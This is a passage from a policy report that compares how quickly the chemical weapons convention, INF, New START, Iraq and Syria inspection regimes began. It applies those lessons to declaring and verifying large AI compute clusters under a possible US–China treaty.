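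Inspectors rated host governments' cooperation above average in more than 90% of inspections, but hosts restricted the use of approved equipment in 37 inspections. In most of these cases, the equipment conflicted with domestic standards or the host excluded certain items from the site. Inspectors also had trouble reaching some sites within the required 12 hours of arriving in the country, sometimes because the airport was too far away. The MIRI draft treaty proposes the same 12-hour limit for AI clusters.

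The inspectorate's own equipment was also not ready. Its portable chemical analyzer was still going through final tests at the end of 1997, so inspectors took no analytical equipment with them that year and used the host's. The analyzer was meant to have a "blinded" mode that would show only whether a sample contained listed chemicals. This mode relied on a library of reference data, which covered less than a tenth of the relevant compounds. The AI equivalent would be an instrument that showed inspectors only whether a chip was training a model. It would need similar testing before an operator allowed it near a working cluster.

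By the late 2010s the OPCW was carrying out about 240 industry inspections a year, compared with 28 in its first seven months. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say it now has about 100 inspectors.

### How inspectors get in without taking secrets out

Facility agreements protect secrets during repeated visits to a known site. Managed access matters most when the host has had little time to prepare, especially in a challenge inspection.

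The first visit to a Schedule 2 plant usually comes before the facility agreement. The inspectorate gives at least 48 hours' notice, and the host country checks the team's equipment at the point of entry. In the United States, the Commerce Department leads on industry inspections, while the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon, handles the team's arrival and escorts it to the plant. Plant staff then brief the inspectors on the site and its safety rules. After the visit, the two sides draft an agreement on which areas future teams may enter, which records they may read and how they will take samples. They have 90 days to conclude it unless both agree the plant doesn't need one.

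These agreements soon fell behind schedule. By the end of 1997 the OPCW's governing council had approved only two, for Schedule 1 facilities in Australia and Sweden, along with temporary arrangements for five American destruction plants. Another 78 inspected sites still had no approved agreement. As in South Africa, the backlog did not prevent first visits.

A member can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the host receives at least 12 hours' notice of the team's arrival. The two sides then negotiate a perimeter around the site, and inspectors can watch vehicles leaving in the meantime. Once inside, the team says where it wants to go. The host may protect secrets unrelated to the treaty by removing papers, covering equipment and logging off computers. It can also limit chemical tests to whether listed substances are present, or let inspectors choose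 a certain number of rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If the host refuses access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance another way.

The idea had precedents, including the 1987 missile treaty. Greco explains that a host under that treaty could cover an object but then had to prove it was not a banned missile, for example by partly uncovering it or letting inspectors measure it. The chemical treaty adapted this approach to whole factories and laboratories, where the secret might be a recipe or a temperature reading.

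No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty entered into force. This could mean that the threat of one deters cheating, or that governments think the consequences of making an accusation would be too serious. Andersson Sundén and colleagues favor the second explanation when a suspected violator has a powerful ally. They propose that an AI treaty let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. The chemical treaty's deadlines are what negotiators could agree to, and no one will know how quickly a real challenge inspection would go until a state requests one.

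### Three years to open American plants

The United States ratified the treaty on 25 April 1997, four days before it entered into force. By the end of the year, inspectors had spent 77% of their working days there, overwhelmingly at government weapons sites. They could not inspect American commercial plants because the government had not yet declared those plants and had no law requiring companies to report or setting terms for foreign inspectors' entry.

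The Office of Technology Assessment had warned in August 1993 that companies might challenge inspections in court under the constitutional protections for private property, and that the resulting delays could seriously embarrass the government. It recommended settling the question in the treaty's implementing law. Industry also wanted the law to exempt confidential data from public records requests and to provide a simple way to claim compensation for lost secrets.

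Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in October 1998, eighteen months after the treaty became binding. The act required officials to get a warrant if an owner refused to admit inspectors, protected companies' confidential information, and set up a procedure for compensation claims. It also allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and it prohibited sending samples abroad for analysis. These two provisions gave other governments an excuse to limit inspections on their own territory.

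The Commerce Department then had to write regulations telling companies what to report and how. It issued them at the end of December 1999, fourteen months after the act. Companies sent in their declarations in 2000, and inspections of American commercial plants began that year, about three years after the treaty entered into force.

Meanwhile, the United States already had data from other countries' declarations. It had asked the inspectorate for the data in 1997, while admitting that it had not yet met all of its own reporting duties, and received it before the end of that year. Two rivals in an AI agreement probably wouldn't accept such an imbalance, so they would want to exchange declarations at the same time.

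Other members were slow to legislate too. By the end of 1997, fewer than a third had told the OPCW what laws they had passed to carry out the treaty. Governments that wanted to inspect AI clusters quickly could avoid much of this delay by preparing laws and reporting forms while still negotiating. American officials had more than four years to prepare theirs between the chemical treaty's signature and its entry into force.

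### Waiting for ratification and doing the work

The treaty could not enter into force until two years after it opened for signature, so the earliest possible date was January 1995. Anil Wadhwa, the OPCW's spokesman, told the Stanley Center that it took two more years because countries were slow to complete their ratifications. Had the 65th state ratified by mid-July 1994, as the Office of Technology Assessment thought likely, the treaty would have started on schedule. The dates divide up as follows:

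| Period | Length | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| January 1993 to July 1994 | 18 months | Writing rules and specifying equipment |
| July 1994 to October 1996 | 27 months | Waiting for enough ratifications, while preparation continued |
| October 1996 to April 1997 | 6 months | Hiring staff and training inspectors |
| April to June 1997 | About 1 month | Receiving declarations and beginning inspections |
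| June to November 1997 | About 5 months | Visiting weapons and Schedule 1 sites before the first Schedule 2 plants |

Without the 27-month wait, the first inspections would have come about two years after signature, and visits to commercial plants about six months after that. This estimate is probably a little optimistic, because the Commission was still working on safety rules, equipment and its laboratory during the wait, and some disputes were still unresolved in 1997.

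The shortest useful measure of the setup time is the seven months between the 65th ratification and the first inspections. Training took most of that time. The organizers could have saved time by starting the course before the last ratifications came in, but they would have risked paying inspectors who had nothing to inspect. They also already had written procedures and thousands of pieces of equipment in storage. When the OPCW had to act within weeks in Syria in 2013, it also had experienced inspectors. An AI inspectorate could aim for seven months only if its founders had done the equivalent preparation beforehand.

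## Inspection regimes that started within weeks or months

Several inspection regimes began much faster than the nuclear and chemical ones. American and Soviet inspectors started work 30 days after their 1987 missile treaty entered into force and covered about 160 sites in the next 60 days. In Syria in 2013, inspectors arrived four days after the decision to send them. The UN inspections in Iraq in 1991 and the New START inspections in 2011 began within six to ten weeks.

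In every case, access had been settled before the start-up period began. Negotiators had already written detailed rules into the two missile treaties. Iraq had lost a war and Syria feared air strikes, so both accepted very broad access at short notice. An AI agreement between the United States and China would have to rely on negotiated rules, because neither country could force inspections on the other.

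### The INF Treaty and a new inspection agency

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, about 2,700 in total. Each could send inspectors to the other's missile sites to check.

The United States had no agency to do this, so Reagan ordered the creation of the On-Site Inspection Agency on 15 January 1988. The Defense Department established it eleven days later, and the first 40 or so staff arrived in early February. Planners expected to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year, according to the agency's official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan 1993).

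Nearly all of the agency's staff came from the armed forces. Some officers had served in units that operated the missiles the treaty banned, while others had been military attachés in Moscow or had helped with the negotiations in Geneva. Many of the noncommissioned officers were Russian linguists. The agency had to teach its staff how to inspect, but they already knew about missiles or spoke Russian.

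*A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency* describes how the agency worked out its procedures by holding mock inspections in the United States and Europe. In June it rehearsed a Soviet visit to a missile depot in Alabama, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Holds a Dry Run for Soviet Inspection of Missile Facilities*. The Soviet Union held mock inspections too.

The treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988, and the two governments exchanged updated lists that day. The Soviet list had 5,439 missiles, launchers and other items at 130 sites, and the American list had 2,332 items at 31 sites. Baseline inspections ran from 1 July to 29 August. Harahan counts 114 American inspections, which covered 129 Soviet sites, and 31 Soviet inspections. At the one remaining Soviet site, a missile factory in Votkinsk, American inspectors set up a permanent watch instead. Inspectors recorded 7,681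 of the 7,771 items on the two lists.

American inspection teams had ten members, and the US Air Force flew into and out of Moscow every day to transport them. A linguist who worked on the inspections recalled that teams were tiring by the end of the first round, when some people had been away from home for two or three months.

### Rules that left little to argue about on site

The INF Treaty's protocol on inspections set time limits for each visit. Inspectors flew to one of eleven named points of entry and had up to 24 hours to announce which site they wanted to see. Their hosts then had nine hours to get them there, and the inspection could last up to 24 hours. Each country had a list of up to 200 approved inspectors, with separate lists for aircrew and for the people stationed permanently at a factory.

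As Harahan explains, the protocol also let inspectors look inside any building, container or vehicle, or under any cover, that was large enough to hold an item the treaty limited. Anything smaller was off limits. This let the host keep secrets in smaller spaces, and the two sides didn't have to argue about access to each space.

This rule depended on knowing the exact size of every missile and launcher, and the two governments were still arguing about those measurements in spring 1988. Their foreign ministers settled the dispute on 11 and 12 May, less than three weeks before the treaty took effect, by agreeing that each side could measure samples of the other's equipment.

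The first inspections came almost seven months after signature and about five months after the United States set up its agency. That is very fast for a regime with so many sites, but the United States had been proposing on-site inspections to the Soviet Union for more than 30 years. Few earlier agreements had included them. One that did, a 1986 accord that let countries observe each other's large military exercises, led to only five inspections in 1987.

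### New START: an old system restarted

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, set similar deadlines. The two countries had to exchange data within 45 days of the treaty's entry into force on 5 February 2011, and inspections could begin after 60 days. Each side sent the other about 100 pages of data in late March, according to Brookings. They used the time before inspections to plan and to show each other some of their equipment, including a B-1B bomber that the United States displayed at an Arizona air base on 18 March.

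Inspections under New START began 67 days after the treaty entered into force. The first American team arrived in Russia on 13 April 2011, according to the State Department's *Commencement of New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty Inspection Activities* (2011). Each country carried out 18 inspections that year, the most the treaty allowed.

New START began quickly because it continued an older system. Its predecessor, START, had been in force from 1994 to 2009, so both countries already had people who knew how to compile the data and run the inspections. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *New START Overview* describes the same basic methods in both treaties: data exchanges, exhibitions, on-site inspections and satellites. Negotiators could therefore concentrate on the changes, which were a new right for inspectors to count the warheads on a randomly chosen missile and a unique identifier for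 every missile and bomber.

The earlier treaty also seems to have shortened the negotiations. The two presidents signed New START nine months after agreeing on its main limits, while START had taken nine years of intermittent talks. The first inspection still came more than a year after signature, and ratification took ten months of that time.

The system started quickly but did not last. Russia later suspended its participation in the treaty, and the United States responded by withholding its own data and suspending inspections, according to NTI's *New START Treaty*.

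### Iraq: inspections as a condition of a ceasefire

On 3 April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Iraq accepted three days later. The Council gave it 15 days to declare what it had, and Iraq delivered its first declaration on 18 April.

The Security Council gave the nuclear inspections to the IAEA and the rest to a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM). The IAEA formed a special team on 15 April, and the first nuclear inspectors began work on 15 May, six weeks after the Security Council's order. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* shows that the agreement on inspectors' rights and immunities in Iraq had taken effect only the day before. Chemical inspections began on 9 June and missile inspections on 30 June.

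IAEA staff already knew Iraq from years of routine visits, but the first team's work was different. Perricos, a member of that team, told the Los Angeles Times (*U.N. Team in Iraq to Assess Nuclear Stockpile*) that "this is not a safeguard inspection". The team combined IAEA staff with UNSCOM experts and planned to stay for only a week.

Iraq had formally accepted the inspections but resisted them. By the end of June it had denied inspectors access to a site, and the Security Council sent a high-level mission to Baghdad to obtain a promise of full cooperation. In September, Iraqi officials stopped one team from using helicopters and confiscated documents about the nuclear weapons program from another. Two years later, Iraq refused to let UNSCOM install cameras at two missile engine test stands until the Security Council warned of serious consequences.

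The UN expected to disarm Iraq quickly, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Inspectors were still working there when the UN withdrew them in 1998.

### Syria: inspectors before the treaty was in force

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013, three weeks after a chemical attack near Damascus. It joined under pressure from Russia and the United States and to avoid American air strikes. The Convention did not formally bind Syria until 14 October, but Syria agreed to apply it immediately and handed over a first list of weapons and sites on 19 September.

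The OPCW's governing council adopted a special timetable on 27 September. The council's decision, *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), gave Syria seven days to add details to its list, including the coordinates of every site, and gave inspectors 30 days to visit them all. The Convention normally allows a new member 30 days for the declaration alone. Inspectors also received an "immediate and unfettered right to inspect any and all sites". If Syria caused delays, the council would meet within 24 hours. The council said the decision set no precedent.

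The first team of inspectors arrived in Damascus on 1 October. Inspectors had visited three sites after ten days, 17 by 21 October, and 21 of the 23 declared sites by 27 October, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *OPCW completes first round of verification activities in Syria* (2013). The other two were too dangerous to visit because of the civil war. In early November, inspectors checked one of them remotely. Syrian personnel carried sealed cameras around the site under the inspectors' guidance, and the inspectors confirmed where and when the recordings were made.

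The mission needed few people. The Trench's *Syria's CW declaration* (2013), which draws on a report by the UN Secretary-General, puts its staff in October at 26 OPCW experts and 50 UN personnel. The UN helped with security, transport and contacts with opposition groups. The OPCW did not need to train new inspectors because the council had allowed it to rehire former ones on short contracts.

Inspectors had visited at least 17 sites before Syria submitted its formal declaration, which OPCW staff in Damascus were helping it finish.

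### What the first lists left out

Iraq and Syria both left a great deal out of their first declarations. Iraq listed some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles, and denied having a biological weapons program. Within a month, it declared more chemical weapons. In August, it admitted to the first biological inspection team that it had done biological research.

That summer, inspectors found that Iraq's chemical and missile programs were much larger than it had admitted, and they began to map the nuclear program that routine safeguards visits had missed. By October 1991, six teams had spent more than 2,000 person-days inspecting nuclear sites in Iraq. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that month that the task had proved "much larger and much more arduous than expected". In March 1992, Iraq made a major new declaration about all three programs but still denied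 having a biological weapons program, according to the Washington Institute.

Syria's omissions lasted far longer. As early as October 2013, a reporter asked the State Department why Syria had declared about 20 sites when American officials had spoken of at least 45. Syria's declared stockpile of about 1,300 metric tons of chemicals left the country in 2014, and other countries destroyed it. But inspectors kept finding gaps in the declaration, and the Syrian government did not explain most of them.

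Syria's government fell in December 2024, and its successors gave inspectors much wider access. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reported that, more than twelve years after Syria joined the Convention, its declaration still could not be considered accurate and complete. The inspectors had resolved only seven of 26 outstanding issues. Besides the 26 locations Syria had declared, they had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in the weapons program. They had visited just over 20 locations since March 2025.

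That May, they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria's new government corrected the declaration in June, adding a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions (Arab News, *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*). It destroyed 42 bombs in August under OPCW supervision. In early November, inspectors identified what they believe is more equipment from the chemical weapons program (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

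The first round of inspection visits in Syria took less than a month, but correcting the country's declaration required a change of government and is still not finished.

### How the four cases compare

| Regime | Clock starts | First inspectors | Early progress | What was already in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Entry into force, 1 June 1988 | Day 30 | About 160 sites in the next 60 days | Detailed access rules, site lists and five months of preparation |
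| Iraq | Security Council order, 3 April 1991 | Day 42 | Six nuclear teams by early October | The IAEA's inspectors and a defeated government |
| New START | Entry into force, 5 February 2011 | Day 67 | 18 inspections by each side in 2011 | Detailed access rules and 15 years of START |
| Syria | OPCW decision, 27 September 2013 | Day 4 | 21 of 23 declared sites by day 30 | The Convention, the OPCW's inspectors and a threat of air strikes |

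All four inspection regimes relied on people who already had most of the skills they needed. Governments also controlled nearly all the sites, so they could order staff to let inspectors in. As Iraq showed, such an order does little if the government doesn't want the inspectors to succeed.

The number of sites mattered less than one might expect. Syria had 23 sites, and the INF inspectors inspected about seven times as many by using more teams and preparing for months.

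### Would AI data centers allow the same speed?

There are probably fewer clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents than there were INF sites, so getting teams to them should not be the main difficulty. Checking each cluster would take longer than checking an INF site, because the average Soviet site had about 42 items on the list, while a cluster of 100,000 chips in eight-chip servers has 12,500 servers. A team that could account for every missile at a base in a day would have to check a sample of the servers instead of all of them.

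Ownership is a bigger obstacle, because a company can go to court to resist inspections, while a base commander has to obey an order to admit inspectors. The INF Treaty did involve one private plant, a Utah factory owned by Hercules that had made rocket motors for the banned missiles. Soviet inspectors lived next to it for years. But Hercules was a military supplier, and the inspectors' permanent post was at the gate and along the perimeter. Inspectors at a similar post outside a data center could watch for chips leaving, and the company would probably object to them less than to visitors in its server halls.

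Data centers also change constantly as operators add new chips and replace broken ones. This may be manageable, because weapons covered by New START moved around too, and the two countries tracked them with identifiers and notifications. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) counts more than 2,300 notifications since the treaty took effect. There are far more chips than missiles, so operators would need to automate the updates or report changes by server or rack rather than by chip.

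Protecting commercial secrets is the hardest part of the missile treaties to copy. The INF size rule worked because a missile is large and most secrets could be kept in smaller spaces. AI chips are small, and they sit in the same racks as the equipment a company most wants to hide. Negotiators could make the rack the smallest item inspectors may examine, but inspectors would then have to trust that each rack contained the declared chips. Giving inspectors more access could leak sensitive information, a risk Scher and colleagues list among the downsides of their own draft.

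The United States and China also have no equivalent of START to build on, but they could use their own inspectors, as the parties to the INF Treaty did. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that bilateral treaties in their database use the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. Each government could set up a national agency soon after signature, without waiting for an international body. The United States did this within seven weeks of signing the INF Treaty.

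Syria's case suggests that two governments could also save time by agreeing to apply an AI treaty provisionally from the day they signed it, so that visits could begin before their legislatures approved it. Without a new law, this would probably work in the United States only at sites whose owners volunteered.

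## Compiling a national declaration of large AI clusters

Inspectors need a list of sites before they can visit any. A government that had prepared could probably list its largest AI clusters within a few weeks, because there are few of them, they are easy to spot, and a handful of companies own most of the chips. Listing small clusters would take far longer. The MIRI draft treaty gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, but according to its appendix, the search for the smallest ones is expected to last two years.

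### Deciding what counts as one cluster

A data center is a building or campus, and it may house several clusters. If a treaty applied its threshold to each building, an operator could stay below it by splitting one cluster between two buildings. Applying the threshold to each network instead would let the operator stay below it by disconnecting a few cables before the count.

The draft by Scher and colleagues is meant to close both gaps. Under its definition, chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on a job. It also limits the chips' combined memory, to make it harder to train a model across many small groups of chips.

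Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, a public database from a research organization, uses a looser definition. It treats nearby buildings (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometers apart) as one site if they share an operator or hardware owner, even if no network connects them. This definition suits a list of places for inspectors to visit, while the MIRI definition suits a limit on training. A register could use both by listing each site and the clusters inside it.

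The unit of measurement also needs to be defined carefully. The MIRI draft compares chips at 16-bit precision. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* compares them at 8-bit precision, at which an H100 is twice as fast, and uses the 16-bit speed for chips that have no 8-bit mode. A chip that matched the H100 at 16 bits but had no 8-bit mode would therefore count as one H100 under the MIRI draft and half an H100 under *AI Chip Owners*. NVIDIA's data sheets can also mislead, because they normally list speeds with sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the figure but doesn't apply to most work.

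Two honest governments could thus declare capacities for the same hall that differ by a factor of two. Near the threshold, that difference would determine whether the site appeared on the list. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. That would be roughly 103,000 H100-equivalents, just above a threshold of 100,000.

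### What the threshold does to the workload

Proposed thresholds vary widely. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, including two that would require licenses for clusters above 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 100 and 1,000 H100s. The MIRI draft's threshold is 16 H100s.

Lowering the threshold enlarges the search much faster than it adds computing power to the register. The table sets rough site counts beside the dates by which the MIRI appendix expects governments to have registered clusters of each size:

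| Threshold in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Sites above the threshold | MIRI target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Perhaps 100 AI sites | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 data centers of all kinds | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1,325 to 30,000 data centers of all kinds | Day 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 data centers of all kinds | Day 100 |
| 16 | 0.016 MW | Unknown | Year 2 |

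The figure of 100 sites is a rough inference from Epoch AI's data. The 99 sites in that data have an average capacity of about 160 megawatts, and 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 85 megawatts at the efficiency of Colossus 2. The other counts are based on a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite. These counts include ordinary data centers with few or no AI chips, and they probably miss many company-owned and Chinese sites. They are therefore estimates of how many places a government might have to check, and the final list of AI clusters would be shorter.

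The Day 1 target assumes a lot of earlier work. In the MIRI plan, governments are tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents and companies have begun installing security equipment before the treaty enters into force. Scher and colleagues estimate in their commentary that locating the large data centers could take "days or weeks", which is a better guide for a government starting without a list.

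They also suggest a slower, staged version. Governments would declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days, those above 10,000 within the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. This would give a state more time to hide chips in the smaller sites. But inspections could start sooner, and governments could meet these deadlines, whereas they would almost certainly miss the faster one.

The 120-day deadline in the main text is hard to reconcile with the appendix. Owners should have reported all their clusters by about day 100, but the authorities would spend much of the next two years looking for unreported clusters of between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. A register handed over on day 120 would probably be missing some of these small clusters. The deadline also covers moving chips from small clusters into monitored facilities. A transparency agreement could omit this step, since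 a government can list chips without moving them.

A high threshold leaves a lot of computing power off the list. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its database covered only 45% of the world's AI computing capacity on 6 November 2026 (90% confidence interval 30% to 78%), although Scher and colleagues believe that relatively few facilities house the vast majority of AI chips. Some of the missing capacity must be in large sites that Epoch AI has not found or has left out because they opened before 2024. The rest is in smaller sites, which a threshold of 100,000 would miss even if every owner reported honestly.

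### Making owners report

A government needs legal power to demand the information, and the United States briefly had a rule that did this. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report it, including its location and total computing power. The initial threshold was 10²⁰ operations a second in a single data center, which is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision or 50,000 at 8-bit. The order didn't specify which precision to use.

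In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have required quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the underlying executive order on 20 January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. This suggests that a president can create a reporting duty quickly and the next president can cancel it as quickly. A treaty partner would want a more durable duty, which Congress and the Commerce Department took 32 months after ratification to create for the chemical treaty.

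The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use and related figures every year. The first reports were due in May 2024, but the detailed rules came late and the deadline moved to September. Five hundred kilowatts is enough for roughly 500 H100s, so the directive covers much smaller sites than the American order did. But operators report electricity use rather than chips, and the directive exempts data centers used only for defense or civil protection. Officials could use the reports as a list of sites to check, though they would still have to ask each operator what chips were inside.

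Governments also hold useful records that they collect for other reasons. American data centers normally need building and water permits, as well as air quality permits for their diesel generators, and local authorities often publish the applications. An application can include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of planned buildings. In China, the National Development and Reform Commission requires an energy review of large construction projects before they go ahead. Officials could start compiling a declaration from these files while lawyers drafted the reporting rule.

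### What each entry should contain

Entries in the MIRI register would be easier to check if they also included power capacity, main users, the condition of the chips and the date of the count. The table lists these four fields after those the draft already requires.

| Field | Who is likely to know it | How others could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Address and buildings | Landlord | Permits and satellite images |
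| Type and number of chips | Owner of the chips | Sales records and a count on site |
| Serial numbers | Owner of the chips | Manufacturers' records |
| Links between chips | Operator | Network plans and a visit |
| Power and cooling capacity | Landlord | Grid records, permits and images |
| Main users | Cloud company | Users' own reports |
| Working, spare, broken or in transit | Owner of the chips | Delivery and disposal records |
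| Date of the count | Owner of the chips | Dated delivery records |

The owner, the landlord and the user of a cluster are often different companies. Stargate Abilene in Texas, for example, has about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. Crusoe developed the site, Epoch AI lists Oracle as its owner, and OpenAI uses it. If all three reported its full capacity and an official added up the reports, the register would show more than three million H100-equivalents.

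The simplest remedy is to count each chip once, in its owner's report, at the building where it stands. Officials can then use the landlord's and user's reports to look for mistakes. Epoch AI similarly attributes rented chips to the cloud company in its ownership data. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* separately estimates how much capacity five leading developers use, including what they rent, so adding the two sets of figures would count many chips twice.

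Some clusters would still be hard to attribute to a single company. Developers and outside investors sometimes own chips jointly with a technology company. Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it out to its own customers. Contracts showing which AI company uses which building are often secret, so the reporting law would have to override confidentiality clauses.

A treaty must also settle which country declares a site. Companies often build abroad, and Chinese companies can rent computing power outside China. The MIRI draft makes each state responsible for clusters within its jurisdiction. Under an agreement between only the United States and China, that rule would leave out a site in Malaysia, even if an American or Chinese company used it. The two governments could cover some foreign sites by also requiring their companies to declare those they own or rent.

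### Checking the total against chip sales

The other side will want to know whether the list is complete. Chip sales are a good place to start checking, because few companies make advanced AI chips and most buyers leave a financial record. In the MIRI plan, governments collect several years of sales records from chip designers such as NVIDIA and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Foreign inspectors could then check samples of those records. Scher and colleagues expect that even secret government projects will usually have bought chips through traceable channels at some point.

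Outsiders already attempt a rough version of such a declaration. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates shipments from company accounts, analysts' figures and news reports. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million, and found that 15.7 million could be traced to an owning company. Of the other 4.5 million, they attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

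Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten wrote that Epoch AI had located facilities housing only about 15% of the chips. That matches the share in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of some 15 million H100-equivalents, but the figure was probably out of date by July. In mid-September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put its coverage at 44% across 86 sites. The database now lists 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment.

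Epoch AI went from covering 13 sites to 86 in about ten months, using mostly public sources and without any power to make companies answer. A government that could demand reports should be able to work much faster. But the latest 13 additions have barely changed the estimated share of capacity covered, partly because companies keep installing chips elsewhere. A declaration built from public sources alone would face the same problem.

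Sales records are least reliable for smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China despite American export controls, and Epoch AI's ownership estimates exclude such chips. Owners who feared losing their chips would have a reason not to report them. An amnesty for past purchases might persuade owners to declare more of them, but the US government would probably find one hard to accept.

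### Finding sites that nobody declared

Satellite images can reveal a large data center without the host's cooperation. Analysts at Epoch AI look for a combination of outdoor or rooftop cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. When they knew only that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings with an Amazon site in Indiana.

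Satellite detection seems to become unreliable below about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten base this limit on a program that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. In his test sample, the program detected every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four sites below that size, the largest of which used 3.2 megawatts.

Four missed sites are weak evidence for a worldwide limit, but there is a good physical reason to expect one. A 10-megawatt AI data center can fit into about 2,000 square meters but often needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are rare on small buildings. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A 1-megawatt data center can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a 0.1-megawatt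 one fits inside a 12-meter shipping container.

Some data centers above the 10-megawatt limit may also be missed. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Analysts could still look for generators and a substation, and Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than civilian researchers can.

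Better chips will gradually weaken the method. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, a 10-megawatt site holds nearly 12,000 H100-equivalents. If efficiency doubles again, the same building with the same cooling equipment will hold about 24,000.

Analysts can also use images to check whether a site is roughly as large as declared. Epoch AI's analysts count the cooling units and their fans to estimate how much heat a site can remove, and therefore how much power its chips can use. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, they calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. They have also made large mistakes, such as first estimating 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

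Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. If a government declared 100,000 H100-equivalents at a site, analysts probably could not tell from the images that the declaration was wrong, even if the real number were 70,000 or 140,000. Finding a row of servers left out of the declaration would require inspectors, although the images could reveal an omitted building.

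Electricity records offer another check, because AI data centers use a lot of power day and night. Cryptocurrency mines do too, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting aluminum smelters to make sure nobody has converted one into a data center. A rival government usually can't obtain another country's electricity records on its own, so the treaty would have to require the host to share them.

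All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide a cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined state might conceal a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They think about a million chips might remain unaccounted for after further tracing, which roughly limits how large a hidden cluster could be. Tighter sales records would lower that limit. It is currently too high to reassure a rival, since a data center with a million H100s would be among the largest in the world.

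### Honest errors that look like cheating

The number of declared chips will almost certainly not match recorded sales the first time the two are compared. Governments need to know what ordinary mistakes look like before they accuse each other.

Double counting makes the declared total too high, so it is unlikely to be an attempt to cheat on a limit. It usually shows up as the same serial number or address in two companies' reports. Unclear product names can have a similar effect. For example, NVIDIA's GB200 "superchip" contains two processors, so a rack with 72 processors contains 36 superchips. If a declared total differs from the sales record by exactly a factor of two, the two sides should first check whether they are counting the same unit.

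Chips in transit make the declared total too low. Chip companies usually record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. The chips then have to reach the data center, and installing them can take weeks or months. Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. If they took a month to reach working clusters, about 670,000 H100-equivalents would be missing from the register at any time. This gap should rise and fall with recent deliveries, and the missing serial numbers should appear in the next update. If the same serial numbers are missing for several updates, the gap needs an explanation.

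Broken chips can cause disputes for years if nobody records what happened to them. The MIRI draft counts a broken chip as a working one until officials certify its destruction. This prevents a state from reporting good chips as broken and moving them elsewhere, but operators would have to store failed hardware until somebody came to check it.

Military sites are harder to distinguish from deception. They could appear as a large building missing from the register, or as chips that a government agency or its contractor bought and never declared. The MIRI draft has no general exemption for them. As a possible compromise, each government could declare the location and capacity of its military sites confidentially to the other. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar under START by exchanging the coordinates and diagrams of nuclear weapons sites in a classified agreement.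 If negotiators exempted military clusters altogether, neither government could tell the other's exempt sites from violations, and both would have a reason to move chips into the exempt category.

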